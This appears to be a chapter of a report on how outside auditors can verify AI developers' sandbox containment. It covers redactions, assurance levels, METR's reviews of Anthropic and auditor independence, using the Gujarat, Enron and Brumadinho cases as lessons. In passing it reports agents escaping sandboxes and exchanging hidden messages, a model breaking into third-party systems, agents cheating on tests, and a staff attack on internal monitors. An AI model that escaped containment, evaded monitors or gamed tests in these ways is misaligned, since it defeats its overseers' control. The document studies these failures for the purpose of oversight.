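Anthropic says it withholds some information because it would help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It said the November redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. Anyone who worries about a race between AI companies has some reason to accept that argument, though it also suits Anthropic's business.

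Limits on publication can also protect other victims. Wijk and colleagues left out some of the search terms OpenAI had used to find transcripts because those terms included the names of outside services that nobody had yet publicly connected with the incident.

Trade secrets are a weak reason to redact findings on whether a sandbox could reach the internet, because such a report needs to say little about training methods or computing budgets. Security is a better reason, since a list of firewall exceptions would help an attacker. But that danger mostly passes once the operator has closed the gap, so delaying publication would be better than withholding the findings permanently.

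The risk that an auditor will leak what it has seen is harder to dismiss. METR (2026) disclosed two of its own security incidents. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google login. A flaw in software the researcher had written with AI silently disabled the login. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its API key, and used METR's credits to run AI models for three weeks. The stolen credits were worth about $600,000, although the developer had given them to METR for free.

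METR was slow to notice because its own tests use enormous amounts of computing and routinely produce strange errors. The key had no spending limit, and there was no way to set one at the time.

In May, attackers probed METR's public systems, possibly to gain access to unreleased models. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases. The database was supposed to hold only results from non-sensitive models, but somebody had put sensitive data in it by mistake. METR took the service down during the attack, then restored it without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher later found and reported it. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug or read anything private.

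METR's internal separation worked in March, when the careless researcher had no access to sensitive material and the stolen key worked only for public models. The separation failed in May, and luck probably helped limit the harm. METR has since hired a head of security and moved its public applications away from its internal systems. It deserves credit for disclosing the incidents, but both began with the kind of unnoticed configuration fault that containment auditors are supposed to find in other organizations' networks.

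### Ways to share more

A company can keep an auditor from losing sensitive data by keeping the data at the company. Casper and colleagues suggested in 2024 that auditors could work in a secure room on site, or run their methods through an interface that never releases the weights. METR's team at Anthropic uses company equipment, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced by OpenAI on 16 November 2026, provides for a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The disadvantage is that auditors depend on their host for computing power and tools, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did.

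Splitting the audit team reduces how much any one person can leak. METR divides its data into four levels, from published results to highly sensitive business information, and keeps the two most sensitive levels behind internal barriers. An auditor could extend this by letting a few people read everything on site while colleagues outside review their reasoning. The colleagues could catch a bad argument, but they would have to trust the on-site readers for the facts.

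Neither measure helps the public, which sees only the final text. The most practical remedy for this is to disclose that redactions were made. METR set out its position in October 2026 in *Our approach to risk assessment*. In the November assessment, it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

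Someone who has read the original can also judge whether the redactions were fair. When Anthropic published a redacted risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it gave METR the full version, and METR assessed the redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). An auditor can do this for a company's own report, but an auditor's report would need a second outside reviewer, because the auditor has already agreed to the redactions.

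OpenAI's November programme, which covers Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, includes several of these ideas. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI and may publicly explain the limits of their work. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

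Conversations with staff are more restricted. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement, which is called *attestation*, or Apollo establishes the fact independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The restriction protects the company from an employee's careless remark. It would also make it harder to report an engineer's admission that nobody had checked the firewall, although an auditor with access to the machines could confirm the fault directly.

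Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outsiders "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of the pledge, and hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to it. The time allowed also varies, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a visit of only six weeks.

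A more basic gap is that none of the four auditors will focus mainly on the sandbox boundary, even though the programme began four months after agents broke through it. Apollo will look for models that work against their developers, Goodfire will study models' internals, and Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will examine misbehaviour in a large training run and expects to test the monitors, which is the closest any of them comes to containment.

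METR has also proposed, according to The Decoder, that companies routinely log incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers conducting the investigations or at least reviewing them. Investigators would then not have to negotiate access from scratch while the company is still dealing with the emergency.

A company can sometimes avoid the access problem by publishing the evidence. Anthropic released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could build on its analysis, and anyone can now dispute its interpretation without signing a contract. This would have been much harder for OpenAI, which had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, but it could probably have released more than thirty excerpts.

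Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, argues more broadly for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra warns that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" where companies make no standardised claims and researchers have no settled methods. If experts judge the risk of losing control of AI from secret evidence, nobody else can learn from their reasoning or build standards on it.

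Her objection has less force for containment, where the claims can be precise and the methods are old. An auditor can list the forbidden destinations in general terms and report whether a test connection reached each one, without revealing any firewall rules. Readers would still have to trust that the auditor ran the tests, but they would know exactly what was tested. If a company wanted to redact the results, it would have to explain what secret it was protecting.

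## How much confidence an audit can give

Two auditors can both report that a sandbox has no internet access, one after reading a network diagram and the other after trying to connect from every machine. A reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell how far to rely on it. Accountants deal with the same problem by stating in each report how much assurance it gives.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

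For *limited assurance*, an accountant mainly questions the company's managers and checks whether the figures look plausible. The accountant then reports only that they found nothing to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong, meaning wrong by enough to affect a reader's decisions. For *reasonable assurance*, the accountant also tests the company's controls, inspects records and confirms balances with outsiders such as banks. The accountant can then give an opinion that the accounts are fairly stated. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not certainty, because accountants check samples and can miss a good forgery.

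Under international standards, an audit of accounts is more demanding than a review of them. By this usage, METR is right to call most of its work on Anthropic's risk reports "reviews".

Negative findings are easy to misread because they depend on how thoroughly the auditor searched as well as on the sandbox. At Irregular, an auditor who had only read the prompts and questioned the staff could have truthfully written "We found no sign of an internet connection" while the connection was open.

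### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues adapt this idea to the leading AI companies with four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Feasible (January 2026 forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; the company's written statements | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited attacks on the safeguards; interviews about who is responsible for what | Already |
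| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; looking for models that hide abilities; comparing practice with policy | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All internals of all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027 |
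| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; inspections at short notice | Verification built into the hardware; several audit teams with no shared dependencies; rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027 |

The forecasts for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues also estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

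The levels differ most in how far the auditor must trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and can expect to find only glaring problems. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, which can expose sloppiness and selective reporting of favourable results, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues expect that a very sceptical reader would not rely on it when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is meant to hold up against a well-funded company determined to cheat, a standard they borrow from arms-control treaties.

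A financial audit giving reasonable assurance is supposed to look for material fraud as well as error, whereas Brundage and colleagues say that AI audits at their two lower assurance levels are less likely to detect fraud. "Moderate assurance" about an AI company is therefore not equivalent to a clean opinion on its accounts.

### "This model cannot reach the internet"

Suppose a developer makes this claim about a model that its own staff and two vendors are testing in forty sandboxes. Brundage and colleagues give sample conclusions for each level, none of them about sandboxes, but they list the access and methods in enough detail to work out what an auditor could say.

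At AAL-1, the auditor can query the model, read an overview of the safeguards and talk to staff. The auditor could honestly report that, according to the company, the model has no internet access during tests, and that nothing the auditor saw in three weeks contradicts this. Because the auditor has not inspected the machines, such a report adds little to the company's own word.

An AAL-2 auditor could report that every forbidden connection failed in ten sandboxes chosen at random, and that the sampled network logs show no outside traffic. That is much better evidence, but it depends on the sample. If two of the forty sandboxes are open, the chance that the auditor's ten include at least one of them is:

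> 1 − (30/40 × 29/39) ≈ 0.44

The auditor would miss both more often than not. Sampling makes sense for interviews and documents, which take hours each, but a connection test takes seconds, so the auditor should test all forty. Even then, the auditor can test only the sandboxes the company has disclosed. If a vendor refuses access, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference unless there is a good reason for the refusal. An accountant in a similar position would qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

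With AAL-3 access, the auditor could say that an automated test had passed before every run in every sandbox for a year, and that records of computing power ruled out a large undisclosed run. The statement would lapse when the model or the network rules changed. It would still not cover flaws that nobody knew about, such as the one in OpenAI's package server. Brundage and colleagues list unknown flaws among the uncertainties that remain at this level.

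The AAL-4 auditor could add that the conclusion holds even if the company tried to cheat, for example by running a copy of the model on hidden machines. But the word "cannot" would still be too strong, because the sandbox software could have an undiscovered flaw, which is just as dangerous when the company is honest.

The 2026 failures involved faults nobody had looked for, flaws nobody knew about and warnings nobody acted on. None of the published accounts describes an operator deceiving an auditor. Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 therefore probably brings the largest gain for containment, provided the auditor tests the machines. Tamper-evident logs belong to AAL-4 but would be valuable sooner, because they protect the record against the agents as well as the company. OpenAI's agents had gained enough control of their message board to edit it.

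### Right about the sandbox, wrong about the company

An auditor can describe a sandbox correctly and still mislead readers about how safe the company is. Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for judging a whole organisation by one of its parts, and they describe four ways to make this error.

*Portfolio blindness* means examining only the most visible or best-behaved system. A developer runs many models, including research versions, partner previews, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could have spent June studying OpenAI's products, found them well controlled, and missed the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

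Configuration drift produces the same kind of error over time. A new tool, a relaxed filter or a different system prompt can alter a model's capabilities even if the model itself stays the same. Operators can also take a long time to notice that a control isn't working as described. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological risks and revised an earlier risk rating for the worse. Whether or not drift caused that gap, an auditor who had read only the classifier's specification would have missed it.

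Brundage and colleagues want things that change faster to be checked more often. Auditors would examine slow-moving things such as safety culture once or twice a year, and review a new model or an incident when it occurs. Automated monitoring would cover settings that can change at any time. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on and become invalid when any of them no longer held.

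Components that seem safe when audited separately can also be unsafe in combination. An auditor who checked OpenAI's network rules, its package server's settings and a single agent's permissions one at a time might have passed all three, and missed that together they gave the agents a way to exchange messages and escape containment. Separate checks can also overstate the risk, since a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk under strong controls.

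The last error is to judge a company by its strong outer boundary when an inner one is weak. Brundage and colleagues worry mainly about theft, since a company may protect its public API well but leave its model weights exposed. At least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen. Containment can have the same mismatch. At Anthropic, for example, the public products have filters against hacking that the test environments lack.

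Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. This advice is sound but expensive to follow. An auditor interested only in containment could get much of the benefit from a complete list of where the company's models run, including vendors' machines, with the date of each location's last connection test.

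### What METR has examined

METR has published more work of this kind than any other outside group mentioned in these cases, so its record is the best guide to how much confidence existing checks provide.

| Published | Subject | What METR had to work with |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of sabotage | The unredacted case, a draft internal review, sample test data, written answers and interviews |
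| March 2026 | A similar case for Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted case, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions |
| May 2026 | Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 would not cause a catastrophe by automating research | The case and additional non-public material |
| May 2026 | Agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | The companies' most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought |
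| October 2026 | The misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal version of the report, and nothing else |
| November 2026 | The automated-research section of the same report | The private version and extensive other internal data |
| November 2026 | How much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic | Data on training, computing power and internal models, and about fifteen interviews |

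The five reviews of Anthropic's reports start from an argument the company wrote. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers broke the argument into claims and rated each on its information, its reasoning and whether they agreed with it. They also had Anthropic complete an "assurance checklist" confirming the assumptions behind their opinion. The answers are not public. An accountant would call them management representations, and relying on them is typical of limited assurance.

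The reviewers agreed that the risk of sabotage was low. Their main objection was that Opus 4 might reason towards bad ends "instinctually", without writing anything a monitor could read. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic had fixed some of the issues in between, so the review also improved the company's argument.

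### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

METR's later reviews were harsher. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, has two major objections. The first concerned tests that the model might recognise as tests. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities and relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems, which made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in others.

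METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. At the time, Anthropic had not yet discovered the January test in which an early version of the same model broke into third-party systems. METR's remark remains accurate because it concerned public use. METR also correctly suspected that there was more misbehaviour nobody had detected, although the examples it had in mind were less serious than a break-in.

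The gap between conclusion and evidence was even wider in May. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. The evidence again included a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating any key field since its release.

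Someone who reads only that METR "agrees" with Anthropic would not learn why. METR was open about its reasons, and using outside evidence is proper. But the absence of public reports is weak evidence about containment. Two of the three companies that Claude broke into had not noticed the intrusion, so for months there was nothing for anyone to report.

METR published two reviews of each Opus 4.6 report, one of the version it first received and one of a later version, and told readers to prefer the review of the earlier version. Other auditors should do the same, because it lets the public see what the company was prepared to claim before anyone challenged it.

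### More access, less for the public to check

Access varied widely even within a single document. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that document is 186 pages long and that Anthropic had raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review of the misalignment section "relatively lightweight" because they had only Anthropic's internal version to work from. They did not change their conclusions before publication.

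An audit that only reviews a written report can test the developer's reasoning but not its sandboxes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes sandboxing in training and evaluations in about a page (pp. 82–83), and no reader could tell from that description whether the barriers worked.

For the automated-research section, METR could compare the report with other internal data, and this time it disputed an important claim, that Anthropic's July models had stayed below the early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the models appeared to have crossed it already (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

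METR made its own assessment of research speed, published the same day, rather than starting from Anthropic's argument. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Readers can judge how much to trust the result far better from these ranges than from a label such as "moderate assurance".

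Redactions increased along with the assessors' access. In 2025 METR found that Anthropic's cuts to its own report were small, clearly marked and justified on balance. In March 2026 Anthropic made five cuts, and METR thought some of the information in one of them could have been made public with little harm. In November, Anthropic cut METR's text rather than its own, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz says the cuts included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration, but he accepts redactions as a condition of getting the report at all. The assessors probably had better grounds for confidence in November than in any earlier review, but the public had to take more of the report on trust.

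### Four companies in one month

Of these projects, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, which covers four companies, is the most closely related to containment. A published summary describes it as a pilot assessment of companies rather than particular models, which is the approach Brundage and colleagues recommend to guard against abstraction errors. METR asked whether agents working inside the companies could start a *rogue deployment*, in which they would run without the company's knowledge or control.

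The *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones. According to another summary of the report, METR analysed 44 documented incidents of misaligned behaviour. Agents had cheated in 16 per cent of their successes on hard tasks. Monitors caught more than 80 per cent of misbehaviour, but only in artificial scenarios. Because METR had no company argument to grade, it had to define the risk and choose the evidence itself.

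As part of the project, a METR employee successfully attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring. According to METR's June progress report (METR, 2026), monitors would have caught the employee almost immediately if they had also covered the employee's notes and brainstorming. Current models have to do much of their thinking in writing, so METR inferred that they would find the same attack very hard. The attack therefore revealed real gaps in the monitoring, but a model would have found them harder to exploit at the time than the employee did.

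### Whether anyone has reached AAL-2

Brundage and colleagues consider METR's 2025 review one of the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's many authors worked at METR, so the classification is not entirely impartial, but it seems fair.

The November assessment of research speed comes closest to AAL-2. It lasted eleven weeks, drew on internal records and interviews, and produced METR's own estimate. But it addressed only one question, which did not require the other work an AAL-2 audit should include: repeating some of the company's safety tests, examining its safeguards with the ability to turn them off, and confirming that the model under examination is the one in use.

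Other parts of AAL-2 exist in separate projects. The attack on Anthropic's monitors was the kind of targeted testing AAL-2 requires, and the four-company report covered more than individual products. But as of the start of December 2026, nobody appears to have combined these parts in one published audit. The forecast was only that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, and Anthropic's willingness to open its records suggests that this was about right. Anthropic has promised that METR will publish the results of its work under the newer, employee-like access, which could be the first example of a full AAL-2 audit.

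Audits of containment are further behind. METR's reviews covered sandboxing only as one safeguard in a larger argument about risk, and no outsider seems to have published an audit of a developer's containment boundary at any level.

### Objections to the levels

One objection is that calling the lowest level an "audit" gives it too much authority. Brundage and colleagues concede that such an engagement would not qualify as an audit by the standards of some other fields, but they include it because it is better than a company's self-assessment. That is a reasonable way to start, but a company could advertise that it had "passed an AAL-1 audit" after outsiders had spent three weeks querying its model. Cotra's argument that talk of auditing is premature applies most strongly to this level.

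The abbreviation "AAL" is also unfortunate because security engineers already use it for Authenticator Assurance Levels, which grade how reliably a system confirms a user's identity at login. Brundage and colleagues discovered the clash after finishing most of the paper. A containment report that mentions AAL-2 could easily confuse the security engineers who read it.

A more serious problem is that each level combines duration, access, methods and the auditor's independence in one number, while real audits can be stronger on some of these than on others. In 2025 METR saw an unredacted safety argument and interviewed key employees, which is typical of AAL-2, but it also accepted checklist answers, which are typical of AAL-1, and a single grade hides that difference. The grades also measure mainly the work that went into an audit, so an auditor could earn a high grade by spending six months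 inside a company with access to model internals, without ever trying to open a connection from a sandbox.

Auditors could avoid much of this by grading each claim separately. A report might give high assurance that forty sandboxes blocked every forbidden connection on a given day, limited assurance that the list of sandboxes was complete, and no assurance about flaws in the package server. METR's reviews already rate claims one by one, so the format would be familiar to the companies.

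## What makes an auditor independent

An auditor can test every connection from every sandbox and still have a reason to report the results too favorably. Engineers who check safety-critical software look for such reasons by treating independence as three separate properties.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE, the engineers' professional association, defines technical, managerial and financial independence in IEEE 1012, its standard for verifying software (IEEE, 2005). NASA's *IV&V Overview* adopts the same three kinds for the agency's independent verification programme.

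For *technical independence*, the checkers must have taken no part in development, must work out the problem for themselves, and should use their own tools, according to a US committee in *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* (National Academies Press). If they have to share the developer's tools, they should test those first, because a faulty tool could hide the same error from both teams.

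*Managerial independence* means that a separate organisation is responsible for the check. That organisation chooses what to examine, how and when, and can report its findings without the developer's approval. *Financial independence* means that somebody outside the development organisation controls the budget, so the developer can't end an awkward check by diverting the money.

IEEE grades five common arrangements on all three:

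| Form | Who checks | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate firm that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's staff, preferably not those who built the system | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
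| Embedded | The developer's staff, who attend the same reviews as the builders and mainly check procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

A checker can therefore have one kind of independence without another. In the early 1990s, the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director rather than to the Space Shuttle programme, whose software it helped to check. But the programme provided part of the office's funding, so the committee judged the office managerially independent and financially dependent. NASA now funds its verification programme from a central directorate, although projects may also pay for services directly.

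AI companies use the word "embedded" differently from IEEE. METR's six people at Anthropic belong to a separate organisation, so their arrangement is closer to IEEE's integrated form. The weakness of this form is technical independence, because people who share an office and tools with developers may come to share their assumptions. But they also find things out sooner. The US Air Force told the committee that findings took longer to reach developers when the checking team was further from them.

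IEEE's financial test covers who controls the budget for the current audit but not who awards the next contract. An auditor with a guaranteed fee may still want the client to hire it again next year.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors who depend on repeat business comes from a two-year experiment at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

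From 1996, Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and reported to the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for filing false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running.

Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

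The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers left 240 under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
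- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. These are the results for particulates, a harmful air pollutant:

| Share of readings | Auditors reported | Engineers measured |
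|---|---|---|
| Old system: above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old system: between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| New system: between 75% and 100% of the limit | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system were apparently inventing figures just low enough to pass. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of their readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut such false readings by about 80 per cent.

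The new system did not simply attract better auditors. Some firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so their lower readings elsewhere were not due to a lack of skill.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants in the comparison group. Nearly all the measurable improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group enlarged the difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

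The dirtiest plants improved most, while the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants. Honest reports would probably have done much less to cut pollution if nobody had been willing to act on them.

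### Why the four changes worked together

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, but they argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay alone would still allow bribes, and if repeat measurements were the only change, auditors would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency.

A little algebra makes the argument clearer. Suppose a false report is worth g to the auditor, in bribes or future business. With probability q, a repeat measurement exposes it, which costs the auditor L in lost work. Lying stops paying when:

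> q × L > g

At Gujarat's rate of q = 0.2, the auditor's potential loss, L, must be more than five times the gain from lying, g. Random assignment and fixed fees lower g, because the plant can't reward the auditor with another contract. A decent fee raises L, because it makes the job worth keeping.

The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, but everyone in the new system got that change at once, so something else could have caused the rise. Auditors under the old system reported more accurately if engineers had recently checked one of their other plants, which suggests the checks had some effect even without the new terms.

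Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries, but the studies of credit ratings they cite suggest a similar pattern. In one study, the ratings of an agency paid by bond issuers differed more from those of an agency paid by investors when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Repeat measurement would transfer best to containment. A second team can try the same forbidden connections and compare results, much as the engineers did with smoke and effluent. It should probably do so on the same day as the first team. A gap of a couple of weeks was good enough for a factory, but staff may rebuild a sandbox in that time. A judgement such as METR's that a model's overall risk is "very low" is much harder to check this way, because no instrument measures overall risk.

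### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Accountants had stricter professional rules than Gujarat's pollution auditors, and a large accounting firm had far more to lose. Yet Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five biggest accounting firms, audited and approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company that hid debts and losses in a network of partnerships. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over several years, and a month later it was bankrupt.

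Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and about $27 million for other work, so Andersen lacked financial independence. It also lacked technical independence, because it had advised on some of the partnerships whose accounting it then approved. When a partner in Andersen's own standards group objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained, and Andersen took him off Enron matters.

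The desire to protect a reputation is not always enough to keep auditors honest. Arthur Andersen had a valuable reputation, yet its staff destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had already stopped auditing public companies.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a non-profit called the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its job, as Brundage puts it in *The Launch of AVERI*, is to audit the auditors. The board decides who may audit public companies, investigates failures and imposes fines. The act also restricted the consulting that auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

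Companies still choose and pay their auditors, now through a committee of independent directors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

### The stability certificate at Brumadinho

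On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back waste from an iron-ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil. The collapse killed 272 people, according to ECCHR, a human-rights group that supports a criminal complaint in the case (*Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees*, 2026). The mine's owner was Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. Four months before the collapse, a Brazilian subsidiary of the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as stable.

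Its engineers doubted that the dam was safe from liquefaction, in which solid waste suddenly starts to flow like a liquid. BBC's *Brazil dam* quotes an internal email of 13 May 2018 about their study of the problem: "everything points that it won't pass". Investigators say the engineers got round this by changing how they certified the dam, attaching conditions such as a ban on explosions around the site, which was unrealistic in mining country.

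A committee that Vale set up to investigate the Brumadinho dam collapse found that TÜV SÜD had lowered the required safety factor below the measured one. The committee added that the scientific article cited to support the lower factor was never meant to set minimum safety factors, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *O rompimento da barragem de Brumadinho foi causada por uma normalização*.

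Prosecutors allege that Vale got the certificate by replacing an auditor that refused to issue one. Engineering News' *Vale fired inspection firm that failed to certify dam* reports that the first firm, Tractebel, would not certify the dam, and that Vale then stopped using Tractebel for regular inspections, citing "divergences" over safety criteria. The BBC reports that two firms refused and lost the work. A prosecutor quoted by Agência Brasil (2020) called Vale's method "retaliation and reward".

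TÜV SÜD also had contracts worth €4 million with Vale at and around the site, including one to assess the liquefaction problem and suggest solutions. Vale's committee identified this consultancy work as a conflict of interest. One TÜV SÜD engineer told police that Vale had pressured him to sign. *Brazil's Vale asks court for inspection firm documents on burst dam* reports Vale's response that the engineer was incriminating only himself.

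Much of this remains in dispute. TÜV SÜD says that the certificate described the dam's condition at the time and came with a very comprehensive report. *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien* (Knauth, 2026) reports that the company has always denied liability, arguing that its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time. About 1,500 claimants are seeking more than €600 million from TÜV SÜD in a Munich court, which was still hearing witnesses in December 2026. In Brazil, the criminal trial of 16 Vale and TÜV SÜD employees opened in February. ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* notes that Munich prosecutors have been investigating a TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 and have not yet brought charges.

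If the emails mean what they appear to mean, the engineers found the weakness eight months before the collapse. Better instruments or more training would not have helped, because their employer found it hard to refuse a client. The case also shows how easily a refusal can stay hidden, since the people living below the dam apparently never heard that another auditor had declined to certify it. Public companies in the United States must announce a change of auditor and disclose recent disagreements with the old one. No such rule covers AI developers, so a company could quietly replace a tester who kept finding open connections.

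### Who pays the people who check AI

The table applies IEEE's three tests to the organisations that now examine AI developers. The grades are rough, since contracts differ.

| Checker | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation vendor hired by a developer | Good for the model, poor for the vendor's own sandbox | Weak, since the customer commissions the work | Weak |
| METR | Good | Partial, since companies can limit scope and redact | Strong on fees, partial on computing |
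| Accounting or security firm hired by a developer | Good, unless it helped design the controls | Partial, since the client agrees the scope | Weak |
| AISI, when it examines a developer's model | Good | Strong over its methods, weaker over access | Strong |

Evaluation vendors are in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors under the old system, because their customers choose them, pay them and can switch to another vendor. This doesn't make them dishonest, but a second source needs to confirm what they say about a customer's containment.

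METR is funded by donations. Its founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR had never accepted payment from leading AI companies for running evaluations. According to *METR*, its page on the donation site Every.org, it also doesn't accept gifts made by those companies' employees or at their direction. But METR does accept free access to models, and the value of the credits stolen from it in March showed that this is a large gift. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it can't remove.

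The greater weakness in METR's independence is managerial. OpenAI set the questions for the Hugging Face investigation, but under IEEE's definition the investigators would have chosen them.

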